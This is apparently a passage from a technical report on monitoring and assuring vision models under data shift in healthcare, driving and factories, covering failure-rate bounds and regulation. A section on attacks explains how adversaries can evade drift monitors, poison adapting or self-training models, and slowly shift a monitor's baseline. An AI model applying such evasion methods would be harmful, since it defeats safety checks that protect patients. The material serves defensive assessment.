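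When Luis and colleagues used a score of this kind at one trust, it flagged a small share of X-rays, most of which had image-quality problems that staff could correct. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* tried to separate adult chest X-rays from children's and from images of other body parts, then tracked the results on a control chart over a simulated 60 days with 100 images a day. Such a chart can reveal a steady trickle of unfamiliar images that staff might dismiss one at a time.

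The threshold again determines the workload. At the German cancer rate, the clinic with 50 cancers a year examines about 8,000 women. If 1% of ordinary examinations exceed the threshold, staff have to review about 80 false alarms a year, more than the number of cancers.

An outlier score does not reliably show whether the model is right. Koch and colleagues note that outlier detection cannot reveal a subgroup shift, because every new image resembles some of the old ones. If a clinic starts to see mainly patients from a group on which the model does badly, no single image looks unusual. The score works best for obvious problems, such as a wrong body part or an unreadable scan. In Koch and colleagues' simulation, all the tests easily detected a switch to photographs too poor to interpret, and the best tests needed about 150 images from each batch.

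A car's software has to make this judgement early enough for the driver to respond, and Tesla's visibility monitor seems to have failed to do so.

### Four responses and their hazards

An alarm does not show what caused it. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* advises hospitals to check the accuracy of the data first, because a recording error can look like a decline in performance. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends that developers, clinicians, IT staff and statisticians investigate together. They can then recalibrate the model, retrain it, let it adapt to the new images or stop using it.

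Recalibration adjusts the threshold or the probabilities without changing the network. It suits a model that still ranks patients well. Guan and colleagues cite a study of seven models for acute kidney injury, which kept their ability to rank patients for nine years while their probabilities became less and less accurate. However, staff may mistake a real change, such as a disease becoming more common, for a fault in the model. A model with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 13.5% of patients when 10% have the disease, and 22% when 20% have it. If the hospital responds by raising the threshold until the rate is 13.5% again, the model can catch at most about two thirds of the cases. Setting a new threshold also requires enough confirmed cases, and the Aberdeen team had to bring in 35 cancers from elsewhere.

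Retraining can adapt a model to new images, but it can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which the model gets worse at tasks that the new data do not cover. Guan and colleagues warn that performance on rare conditions and particular patient groups is at risk. Developers can reduce this risk by mixing old cases into the new training data or by freezing part of the network.

Developers can test each new version of a model before release, but the test can be too lenient. *Robust by Design* (Daouk, Becker and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that retrains a kidney-tissue classifier and accepts the result only if no performance measure falls by more than 5% of its previous value. In each of five separate trials, the researchers added one new image and retrained the classifier. Accuracy and AUROC hardly changed, but sensitivity fell every time, from 62.6% to between 59.9% and 61.1%. All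 five versions passed, and Daouk and colleagues call the changes negligible.

One image among more than 8,000 is unlikely to have caused the fall in sensitivity, so retraining alone probably changes sensitivity by this much. But if a hospital compared each version only with the one before, ten successive relative losses of 3% would lower sensitivity from 62.6% to 46% without any version failing the test. Comparing every version with the original would prevent this.

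The system also adds images only if they resemble the old ones and the model is confident about them, and it labels them with the model's own predictions. This excludes unusual images, but those could improve the model most. Doctors' labels have a related weakness if the doctors saw the model's output first, because they may have copied its mistakes.

Adaptation during use changes the model as images arrive, usually without labels. In a simple version, the network rescales each internal feature, x, using the mean, m, and standard deviation, s, of the current batch:

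(x − m) / s

If a new scanner raises a feature by the same amount in every image, subtracting the new mean removes the change. But this also removes changes caused by sicker patients. If a feature is high in tumours and all of one morning's slides come from a cancer clinic, the batch mean is high too, and the tumours look average after rescaling. The method also keeps changing the model, so a test result from last month may not describe the model in use today.

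Withdrawing the model stops its errors but also removes its benefits, such as finding extra cancers, as Vara's safety net did. It is practical only if people can take over the work. Suppose the clinic with 8,000 examinations a year had let software alone report the 60% it classed as normal. Returning to double reading would add 9,600 readings a year, or about 185 a week, and the clinic may no longer employ the radiologists to do them. A false alarm would create the same extra work without any drift to correct.

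### Attacks on monitors and on adapting models

None of these monitors gives much protection against a few targeted images. A fraudster who alters 20 of 4,000 skin photographs changes only 0.5% of the batch. The smallest change Kore and colleagues simulated was ten times as large, and their test often missed much bigger ones. An adversarial alteration can also be much subtler than a change of patient group, so it may shift the batch average even less.

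A CUSUM chart on labelled outcomes has a different weakness, because it relies on the labels being correct. When an insurer accepts a harmless mole as melanoma and pays for its removal, the claim may be recorded as a correct positive. The chart then includes the successful attack among the model's correct predictions.

An out-of-distribution score does look at each image, but an attacker who knows the score can treat it as one more limit. If s is the score and t the threshold, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

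maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ in Δ with s(x + δ) ≤ t

Fooling both the model and the drift monitor is harder than fooling the model alone, especially for an attacker who has to guess how the monitor works. But the monitor's score normally comes from another neural network, which also relies on fragile features. A small distance from the reference images is therefore weak evidence that an image is normal when someone may have altered it on purpose.

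Random audits select images regardless of how they look to a network. If 20 of 4,000 images are fraudulent, an independent check of 100 chosen at random has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them. The reviewers would have to compare each file with the original or examine the patient, because an altered photograph may look normal.

A model that adapts gives attackers another way to interfere with it, since one person's images can change the answers for everyone else. For example, a model might rescale its features using the mean and standard deviation of each batch of 20 images. In 18 ordinary images, a feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a value of 3 indicates a tumour. If an attacker submits the other two images, each with a value of 10, the batch mean rises to 1 and the standard deviation to about 3.1. Another patient's value of 3 then becomes 0.6, which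 no longer indicates a tumour, even though the attacker did not alter that patient's image.

Self-training is vulnerable to the same kind of interference. An attacker could design an image that resembles the training data but that the model classifies confidently and wrongly. The image would pass filters like those of Daouk and colleagues, and the system would add it to the training set with the wrong label. Testing the model on a fixed set of ordinary images would reveal the damage only if the damage affected how the model classifies such images.

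Slow changes can degrade the monitor as well as the model. Rafael-Palou and colleagues tested a monitor that gradually replaces its original reference data with recent outputs from the site. It updates the reference only when it detects no drift. This keeps sudden changes out of the reference, but a change that stays below the alarm level at each step can still enter it.

A supplier could exploit the same weakness in a factory. On the production line with the ageing lamp, good parts score 10 on average and the factory rejects anything above 14.7. Suppose the inspection software resets its baseline every month to the average score of the parts it has accepted, and keeps the threshold 4.7 above that. The supplier lets quality slip so that parts score 1 point higher each month. The line rejects about 3% of them instead of 1%, an increase that may not raise concern. After five months the threshold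 is close to 19.7, and the share of the original defects that the software catches has fallen from 90% to about 12%. Because each month's parts differ so little from the last, the factory would have to keep a set of the original good and defective parts and run them past the camera regularly to notice the change.

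## Bounding a failure rate with test data

A hospital, carmaker or factory has to predict a vision model's failure rate from tests before using it. The number of test cases limits how low a rate they can prove, and the proof holds only while later cases come from the same distribution as the test cases.

### No errors in n cases

Suppose a model errs on a share p of cases, and a developer tests it on n independent cases from the distribution it will meet in use. The chance that it gets all of them right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a perfect result would have had only a 5% chance:

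(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

A model that makes no errors on 3,000 images has an error rate of at most about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. To show a rate ten times lower, the developer needs ten times as many images.

The 95% confidence level means that a model whose true failure rate is above 3/n has less than a 5% chance of passing the test. The probability that a model that passes has a true failure rate below 3/n is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how likely the rate was to be below 3/n before the test.

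If the model makes k errors, the upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer errors would have had a 5% chance:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) [n! / (i!(n − i)!)] pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

The table gives the results for 3,000 images.

| Errors | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.56% |

An exact binomial interval has a lower limit as well as an upper one, and allows up to a 2.5% chance of error at each instead of 5% at one. ProFound AI flagged 23 of 35 cancers on the Philips machine, which gives an interval of 48% to 81% for the share of cancers the software flags. The interval is called exact because it uses binomial probabilities directly. The common normal approximation fails when errors are rare, and gives an interval of zero width when there are none.

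### What counts as a case

In a bound on a miss rate, n is the number of cancers, pedestrians or defects, not the number of images. At the German screening rate, 3,000 mammograms include about 19 women with cancer. If a model finds all 19, the result shows only that it misses at most 15% of cancers. To show a miss rate of at most 1%, the model would have to find all of about 300 cancers, which would require about 48,000 examinations.

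The cases also have to be independent. A car's camera takes 3,000 pictures in 100 seconds, and these might show only ten pedestrians. If the detector finds all ten in every picture, the evidence is closer to ten cases than to 3,000, and the bound for ten cases is 26%.

In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) count each decision by a car's safety monitor as one case, but accept that the cases are at best approximately independent. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) give the software a separate probability of failing on the case immediately after a failure.

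Someone also has to judge which decisions were errors. If a monitor makes the car brake and nobody is hurt, the braking may still have been unnecessary. Engineers can simulate what would have happened without braking, as Salako and Muhammad describe, but the error count then depends on the simulation.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, applied the zero-failure bound to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is no worse, it would have to cover

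n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years.

The test requires at least 275 million miles, which is enough only if there are no deaths. With one death, the exact binomial bound requires about 435 million miles. A safe car could easily fail the test, because one twice as safe as the average driver would have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death.

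Measuring the death rate takes much longer than bounding it. Kalra and Paddock calculate that the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, with 96 deaths, to estimate a rate of 1.09 to within 20%. If the cars were 20% safer than people, the fleet would have to drive more than 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of proving that they were safer at all. The calculation also treats the human death rate as fixed, although it fell by more than a third between 1994 and 2013.

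Less serious events are easier to test for because they are more common. The zero-failure bound requires 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. But a low crash rate does not prove a low death rate, since a car could avoid most minor collisions and still fail to detect pedestrians at night.

All these figures are for the whole car. At 25 mph, a camera taking 30 pictures a second would take over a trillion pictures in 275 million miles. Most detection errors in those pictures would do no harm, so a bound on the death rate is little help in estimating the detector's error rate, and vice versa.

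### Why longer tests do not solve the problem

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue that testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates. One of their examples is the requirement that critical systems in civil aircraft have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour.

They use Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior, a probability distribution for the failure rate before the test, and updates it with the results. If an assessor starts with no useful knowledge and the software then runs for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another t hours is

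t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore gives only even odds of running another thousand without failure. For even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the software would first have to run for a billion hours without failure, which is about 114,000 years.

Prior knowledge can raise these odds, but then the result comes mostly from the prior. In a simple version of their model, an assessor who initially gives the software even odds of running for b hours without failure will, after a failure-free test of t₀ hours, give it even odds of running for another b + t₀ hours. To reach even odds of a million hours after a 1,000-hour test, the assessor has to start with even odds of 999,000 hours.

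Littlewood and Strigini also examine where such a strong prior could come from. A good record with similar products gives only limited support. If a company's development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, an assessor who initially knew nothing about the method would put the chance of another success at (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 92%. Using two independently written programs is safer than using one, but both tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, as two pedestrian detectors would in thick fog.

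Fixing errors during testing has diminishing returns because the most frequent faults tend to appear first. In one set of test data, the ratio of total testing time to the estimated mean time to the next failure rose from 22 after 40 failures to 70 after 130.

Littlewood and Strigini's earlier paper is about conventional software, but its statistical argument does not depend on how the software works. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they still stand by the earlier paper's basic message but reject the idea that it set one numerical limit for all systems. Faster computers have made very long simulated tests possible, but assessors then have to trust the simulator. For a vision model, this means trusting that simulated pedestrians are as hard to detect as real ones.

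The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for software but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to show that way, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. One alternative is to design the whole system so that no single program needs such a low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini cite UK nuclear guidelines under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed higher reliability had to have a separate safety mechanism.

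### Adding prior evidence

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) accept that some targets are too strict to verify, but argue that Kalra and Paddock ignore what engineers know about a car before it goes on the road. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, lets the assessor state only the part of the prior that the evidence supports, such as a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering target ε. The method then uses the prior that gives the least favourable result among those consistent with this statement.

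Suppose the assessor wants to claim that the rate is at most p, where p is higher than ε. With no failures, the worst prior puts the good cars exactly at ε and the bad ones just above p, where the test has the most trouble telling them apart. After n miles without a failure, the confidence in the claim is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

In the example, ε is one hundredth of the human death rate and p equals the human rate. No car can have a death rate below one in 10¹⁵ miles, because a tyre or engine can fail however good the software is. The table shows the miles needed for 95% confidence that the car is no worse than a human driver. The same theorem gives the one-death column.

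| | No deaths | One death |
|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial bound | 275 million | 435 million |
| Conservative Bayesian, θ = 90% | 69 million | 1.6 billion |
| Conservative Bayesian, θ = 10% | 476 million | 2.0 billion |

One death counts so heavily against the car because, under the stated belief, a good car could be almost perfect. A death in such a car would be very unlikely, so the method treats one as strong evidence that the car is bad.

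The reduction from 275 million to 69 million miles depends on the assessor being 90% confident beforehand that the car meets the target. An assessor who was already 95% confident would need no miles at all. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. Most of the assurance would then come from that subsystem rather than the vision model. One of the researchers behind this approach says in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, that strong claims remain hard to prove.

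Poor records can make a Bayesian claim too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that makes one error after a long run without any. If the log does not record whether the error was a false positive or a false negative, a finite number of further correct decisions restores the assessor's confidence. If the log records a false positive, no number may be enough, because the assessor's stated beliefs might allow a good monitor to make only false negatives. An assessor with the less detailed log would then approve a monitor that the fuller log could not support. To keep a single error from ruling out a good monitor, the assessor has to justify a minimum rate for each type of error.

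### Moving to another city or season

A test result applies to one version of the software (*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021)) and one set of conditions. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of the evidence carries over when either changes. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, just enough to support the claimed limit on its death rate there. If the assessor is certain that a second city is no more dangerous for the car, the car needs no new miles to support the same limit there. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, the car needs 19 million more miles, and at 80% it needs 170 million.

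The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles needed in the first city, where the assessor was 90% confident that the car met its target. In the second city, the assessor has only the weaker belief that the car is probably no worse than before.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply a similar method to a car that moves from winter to summer driving. In their example, difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and they use this difference to support 90% confidence that summer is no worse. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure then replace only about 120 summer scenarios. The 90% is a judgement, because no formula derives it from the 14% and 9%. It could be wrong if the detector's real difficulty is low sun but the list of difficult scenarios consists mainly of rain and darkness.

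### How far a shift can raise the error rate

A guarantee that needs no such judgement has to allow for the worst shift of a given size. The total variation distance between the old and new data is the largest difference in probability that the two give to any set of cases:

TV = max over sets A of |P_new(A) − P_old(A)|

A case here is an image with its correct label. One such set, E, contains every case that the model gets wrong. Its probability is the error rate, so

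new error rate ≤ old error rate + TV

If a test has shown an error rate of at most 0.1% and the distance between the old and new data is 2%, the error rate on the new data is only guaranteed to be at most 2.1%, because the model could fail on all of the new 2%. More testing on the old data hardly helps, since even a model with no errors on that data would have a guarantee of only 2%.

The bound covers label shift and concept shift as well as changes in the images, but it is usually very pessimistic. When the delivery vans' share of night driving rose from 10% to 50%, the total variation distance was 40%. The bound allows the detector's error rate to rise from 1.7% to as much as 41.7%, while the estimate from importance weighting was 4.5%.

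The bound can also become useless when images change only slightly. If a new camera makes every image a little brighter, so that no new image exactly matches an old one, the distance is 100%, even if the model's answers don't change.

### Certified accuracy within a Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem because it counts a slight brightening as a small shift. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* obtains its accuracy certificate by changing each image at random, for example by altering the colours, before it goes into the model. An original image and a slightly redder copy then produce nearly the same range of altered images, so the model must be right about equally often on both.

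If ε is now the Wasserstein distance and the random changes are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, accuracy can fall by at most

erf(ε / (2√2σ))

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1. The paper measures colour changes in powers of two, so making red 7% brighter is a change of about 0.1. With σ = 0.5 and an average change of 0.1, accuracy can fall by at most 8 points. To get a guaranteed accuracy on the new data, the developer subtracts this from a lower bound on the old accuracy, which the paper calculates with the exact binomial method.

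The strongest result for colour changes was a guaranteed accuracy of 87.1% on CIFAR-10, whatever the size of the colour shift. The model could still be wrong on almost 13% of images. The guarantee also covers only colour changes. If a new scanner sharpens the image as well, no colour change can turn the old image into the new one, so the distance between them is infinite and the guarantee no longer applies.

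Adding noise to the pixels covers any kind of change to an image, but only if the change is small. The scanner that changed each value in a small tissue image by 10/255 moved the image a distance of 6.5. At that distance, with σ = 0.25, the formula allows accuracy to fall by almost 100 percentage points.

### Conformal prediction

In conformal prediction, the software returns a set of possible answers, and the method bounds how often that set leaves out the correct one. A hospital could let the software report mammograms whose set contains only "clear", and send those with both "clear" and "cancer" to a radiologist.

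To limit these omissions to a share α, the developer takes n labelled images that the model was not trained on and scores how badly the model did on each, for example as one minus the probability it gave the correct label. The developer then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. With 999 images and α = 1%, this is the 990th score. For a new image, the software scores each possible label the same way and keeps those that score no higher than the threshold.

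The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the old images and the new one are equally likely to have arrived in any order. The new image's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990. This holds for any model, although a poor one will produce many sets with more than one answer.

The 99% guarantee is an average over all images. Fewer than 1% of women in screening have cancer, so the software could leave "cancer" out of the set for every woman who has it and still meet the guarantee. The developer can prevent this by setting a separate threshold for each class, but needs enough confirmed cancers to set the threshold for cancer.

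A shift breaks exchangeability. If an upgrade to an X-ray machine changes the scores, the new image is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The total variation bound still applies, so a 1% omission rate could rise to 3% if the distance is 2%.

Under covariate shift, weighted conformal prediction can restore the guarantee. The method counts each old image in proportion to its importance weight and sets the threshold at the score below which the required share of the total weight lies. The new image's score is unknown, so the method counts its weight as if the image had the worst possible score.

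For the vans, each night image counts nine times as much as a day image. A new night image then carries about 0.5% of the total weight, which is below the 1% omission rate allowed. If only 10 of the 1,000 old images had been taken at night, a new night image would carry 4.8%, and the software would have to return every possible label for every night image, which is safe but useless. The method also depends on correct weights, and it does not work for concept shift.

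### Who could know the size of the shift

All these guarantees need information about the new data that a developer does not have when selling a model. A hospital or carmaker can collect images later, but comparing them with the old ones usually gives only a lower bound on the shift. If a classifier can tell equal numbers of old and new images apart with accuracy A, the total variation distance is at least 2A − 1. At 60% accuracy, for example, the distance is at least 20%. At 50% accuracy, the distance may still be above zero, because a better classifier might find a difference.

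Setting an upper limit on the distance requires knowing how the images were produced. If a screening service moves 2% of its examinations to a new machine and nothing else changes, the distance is at most 2%, however different the new images look. The service can count those examinations using the technical data stored with each image, and a factory can count the parts from a new supplier. Both must assume that the remaining cases are the same as before, which is more reasonable under a factory's fixed lamps than on a public road.

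Testing the model on fresh data is often more useful than estimating how far the data have shifted. If it makes no errors on 3,000 labelled cases from the new conditions, its error rate under those conditions is at most 0.1% at 95% confidence, however large the shift was. This works well for common errors on a production line. It is harder for missed cancers, because a clinic with 50 cancers a year would need six years to collect 300 cases, and its machines would probably change before then.

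### Adding attacks to the error rate

Suppose attackers alter a share a of the inputs. If p is the error rate on ordinary inputs and q the error rate on attacked ones, the overall rate is

(1 − a)p + aq

The table uses p = 0.1% and q = 90%.

| Share of inputs attacked | Overall error rate | Share of errors caused by attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0% |
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 47% |
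| 1% | 1.0% | 90% |

An insurer that checks a million photographs a year would have about 1,090 errors if attackers altered 100 of them, and about 9,990 if they altered 10,000. The original test would be equally valid in both cases because it measured only p.

Testing with known attacks gives only a lower bound on q. Certified robustness gives an upper bound, but only for changes within the certified radius and only if attackers choose images at random. An attacker who can choose the images would pick ones without a certificate, and q could then be close to 100%.

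Shift can change p and q together. If attackers altered 1% of the tissue slides that Alhamoud and colleagues tested, the defended model's overall error rate would be 4.8% at the original hospitals and 8.9% at the unseen one. Nearly all of the increase comes from ordinary errors, so rare attacks have little effect on the overall rate when a model's ordinary error rate is high. The overall rate is less relevant to a patient whose slide has been altered.

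An insurer might try to estimate a from past claims. If it investigated 30,000 claims and found no altered photographs, the zero-failure bound on a would be 0.01%. This assumes that investigators can recognise an altered photograph and that future claimants will behave like past ones. Fraud, unlike fog, can become more common once people learn that a model handles it badly. If someone starts selling software that alters photographs, a could rise from almost nothing to 1% within months, and q would rise too because the attacks would be better. Attackers may also stop or change methods when the insurer introduces a new check, so even a correct estimate can soon be out of date.

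The insurer can limit *a* more reliably by controlling who can alter an image. If 99.5% of photographs come from cameras that store a digital fingerprint, and the insurer checks every fingerprint, *a* is at most 0.5% for alterations made after the picture was taken. With *p* = 0.1%, the overall error rate is at most about 0.6%, even if every attack succeeds. This limit does not depend on what attackers did in the past, but it fails if they learn to forge the fingerprints.

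## Assurance practice in healthcare

A hospital can bound a model's miss rate only with labelled cases from its own machines, which regulators rarely ask for. In the United States, the FDA reviews the manufacturer's evidence before sale, and the manufacturer handles later changes to the model. The hospital itself mostly has to notice when its patients or scanners change.

### Evidence before sale

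Nearly all radiology AI reaches the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is as safe and effective as one already legally on sale. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that only 3 of 1,059 cleared radiology AI devices had registered prospective trials.

Manufacturers typically measure sensitivity and specificity on stored images from several hospitals. If a test includes 50 cancers from each of four hospitals and the model finds 180 of the 200, the exact binomial interval for its sensitivity is 85% to 94%. This interval applies to the average over the four hospitals, and the model could have found 48 of the 50 cancers at three of them but only 36 at the fourth. A buyer whose machines resemble the fourth hospital's could then expect the model to miss about 28% of cancers, nearly three times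 the average.

### Changes planned in advance

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission before it makes a significant change to a cleared model. A predetermined change control plan avoids this for changes that the FDA has authorised in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts:

- The description of modifications lists what may change, such as retraining on new data or adding support for another scanner.
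- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release the new version, and which test results count as a pass.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change.

A mammography company might plan to retrain its model for a new X-ray machine. Its protocol could require the retrained model to be at least as sensitive as the old version in a test on 300 cancers imaged on that machine. It could also require the company to restore the old version if the share of women flagged at any hospital rose by more than a set amount after the update. A change outside the plan can still require a new submission, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), which summarizes the August 2025 version of the guidance.

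A change plan limits the harm from updates to the model, as measured on the manufacturer's test data, but it does little about a change at the hospital unless someone notices it. When the X-ray software changed in Aberdeen, Mia stayed the same, so a plan would have helped only after staff had seen the jump in recalls and asked for a new threshold. FDA guidance does allow manufacturers to name drift as a trigger for retraining.

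*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) for only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. According to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), 72% of the plans publicly reported all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of modifications, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. The four did not include a rule for returning to the previous version.

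The scoping review *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* identified 34 radiology AI devices with such plans, 22 of them cleared in 2025. It scored their public summaries for completeness on a scale from 0 to 8, and the average was 5. The abstract describes continuous monitoring and predefined drift triggers as absent from the summaries, but its conclusion calls such controls "sparse". "Sparse" is more accurate for monitoring, because the summary for MammoScreen BD, a breast-density product, mentions alerts and monitoring at clinical sites.

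The full plans are confidential and may contain triggers that the summaries omit, but hospitals cannot rely on triggers they have not seen. A hospital may not even know that a plan exists. For nine of the 34 devices, the FDA's database and the device's own summary disagreed about whether there was one, and the reviewers had to resolve the discrepancy by hand.

### FDA duties and recommendations

FDA guidance is not binding, but statutes and regulations require manufacturers to run a quality system and report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. Hospitals must also report these events. The reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate because they don't count the examinations in which nothing went wrong. In addition, if a cancer is found two years after the software missed it, the error may never be reported.

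Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act also imposes binding cybersecurity duties on manufacturers of devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. They must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, maintain processes for keeping the device secure, and list its software components. These requirements make it harder for an intruder to alter images or replace the model. However, the section sets no minimum robust accuracy and offers little protection against a dishonest dermatologist who is already authorized to submit photographs.

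The FDA's broader guidance on AI devices is still a draft. The agency published the 67-page document in January 2025 (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). It covers the contents of a marketing submission and the design, deployment and maintenance of the device, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The final version was in the second tier of an earlier FDA priority list, but on 1 October 2026 the agency moved it to the top tier for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

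In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledges that the usual retrospective tests and static benchmarks "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It asks what should trigger closer evaluation and how companies define and respond to a decline in performance. The FDA stressed that the request was neither draft nor final guidance, so manufacturers still have no official threshold for drift.

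In August 2026 the FDA issued a discussion paper on generative AI devices, which include vision models that draft radiology reports. Two such products for chest X-rays have received Breakthrough designation, which speeds up development and review but is not clearance (Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026)). The discussion paper sets no requirements, but according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), it raises the idea of accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. This approach is safest for errors that show up quickly. A CUSUM chart at a single clinic can take months or years to raise an alarm about missed cancers, and patients would bear the extra risk in the meantime.

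### European device law and the AI Act

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect data on their products after sale and to report serious incidents. They must also report any statistically significant increase in less serious incidents that could affect the balance of benefit and risk. This is the closest either jurisdiction comes to a binding requirement to report drift. However, the manufacturer chooses the statistical method, and the count includes only incidents that someone has recognised.

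Article 15 of the EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, which include many medical imaging models. Manufacturers must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life and declare its accuracy in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also guard against poisoned training data and adversarial examples. The article does not specify a minimum accuracy, an acceptable failure rate or the size of attack a system must withstand. A declared sensitivity of 90% would still be measured on the manufacturer's test images, so it would have the same limits as the figure in an FDA submission.

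The duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety law covers, which should include imaging models sold as medical devices.

Under both US and EU rules, a manufacturer that wants to change a model without a new approval must describe how it will collect data and retrain the model, and must monitor its quality in real use (*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024)).

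### Counterfactual stress tests

A hospital that plans to replace a scanner may have no labelled images from the new one. Developers often test for such changes by brightening or blurring old images, which may look nothing like what the new scanner produces. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, instead generate an estimate of how the same patient would have looked on another machine:

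1. They train a generative network on images labelled with the scanner type and, for chest X-rays, the patient's recorded sex. The network learns to compress an image into a set of hidden numbers and to rebuild it from those numbers and the labels.
2. They give it a test image, keep the hidden numbers and change the scanner label. The rebuilt image should show much the same anatomy with the look of the other scanner.
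3. They run the diagnostic model on the rebuilt images and compare its performance with that on the originals.

The team then checked these forecasts against real images from the other scanners. The table gives the average error in percentage points. For chest X-rays, the task was to detect pneumonia, and performance was measured by average precision, which summarises how many of a model's alarms are correct as the threshold varies. For mammograms, the task was to grade breast density, and performance was measured by AUROC.

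| New scanner | Best of five simple edits | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, Philips | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| Chest X-ray, IDC | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Mammogram, Senograph 2000D | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Mammogram, Lorad Selenia | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Mammogram, Clearview CSm | 1.3 | 0.3 |

The generated images were clearly better than the best edit for two of the five scanners and about as good for the others. This comparison slightly favours the edits, because a developer would not know in advance which one would come closest. The generated images also correctly predicted whether performance would rise or fall in every test on the two chest X-ray scanners and in 96% of the mammography tests. But they underestimated the size of the loss in mammography, most of all on the Senograph 2000D.

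For the chest X-ray scanners, forecast and real changes had a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best simple edit. The figure is high partly because it pools two opposite shifts. The models got worse on Philips images and better on IDC images, so a forecast that got only those directions right would already have a high correlation. Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree and is 1 when they match, was only 0.49, so a hospital could not rely on the method to pick the best of several similar models.

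The generative network had also trained on images from the target scanners, though without diagnoses. The method can therefore help a hospital about to buy a machine already in use elsewhere, but it cannot simulate one that nobody has used. Both performance measures concern ranking, so the published results don't show whether the method would have predicted the threshold problem in Aberdeen. The method gives a forecast but no upper bound on the error rate, so it is most useful for deciding which scanners to test first with real patients.

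### Acceptance testing at the hospital

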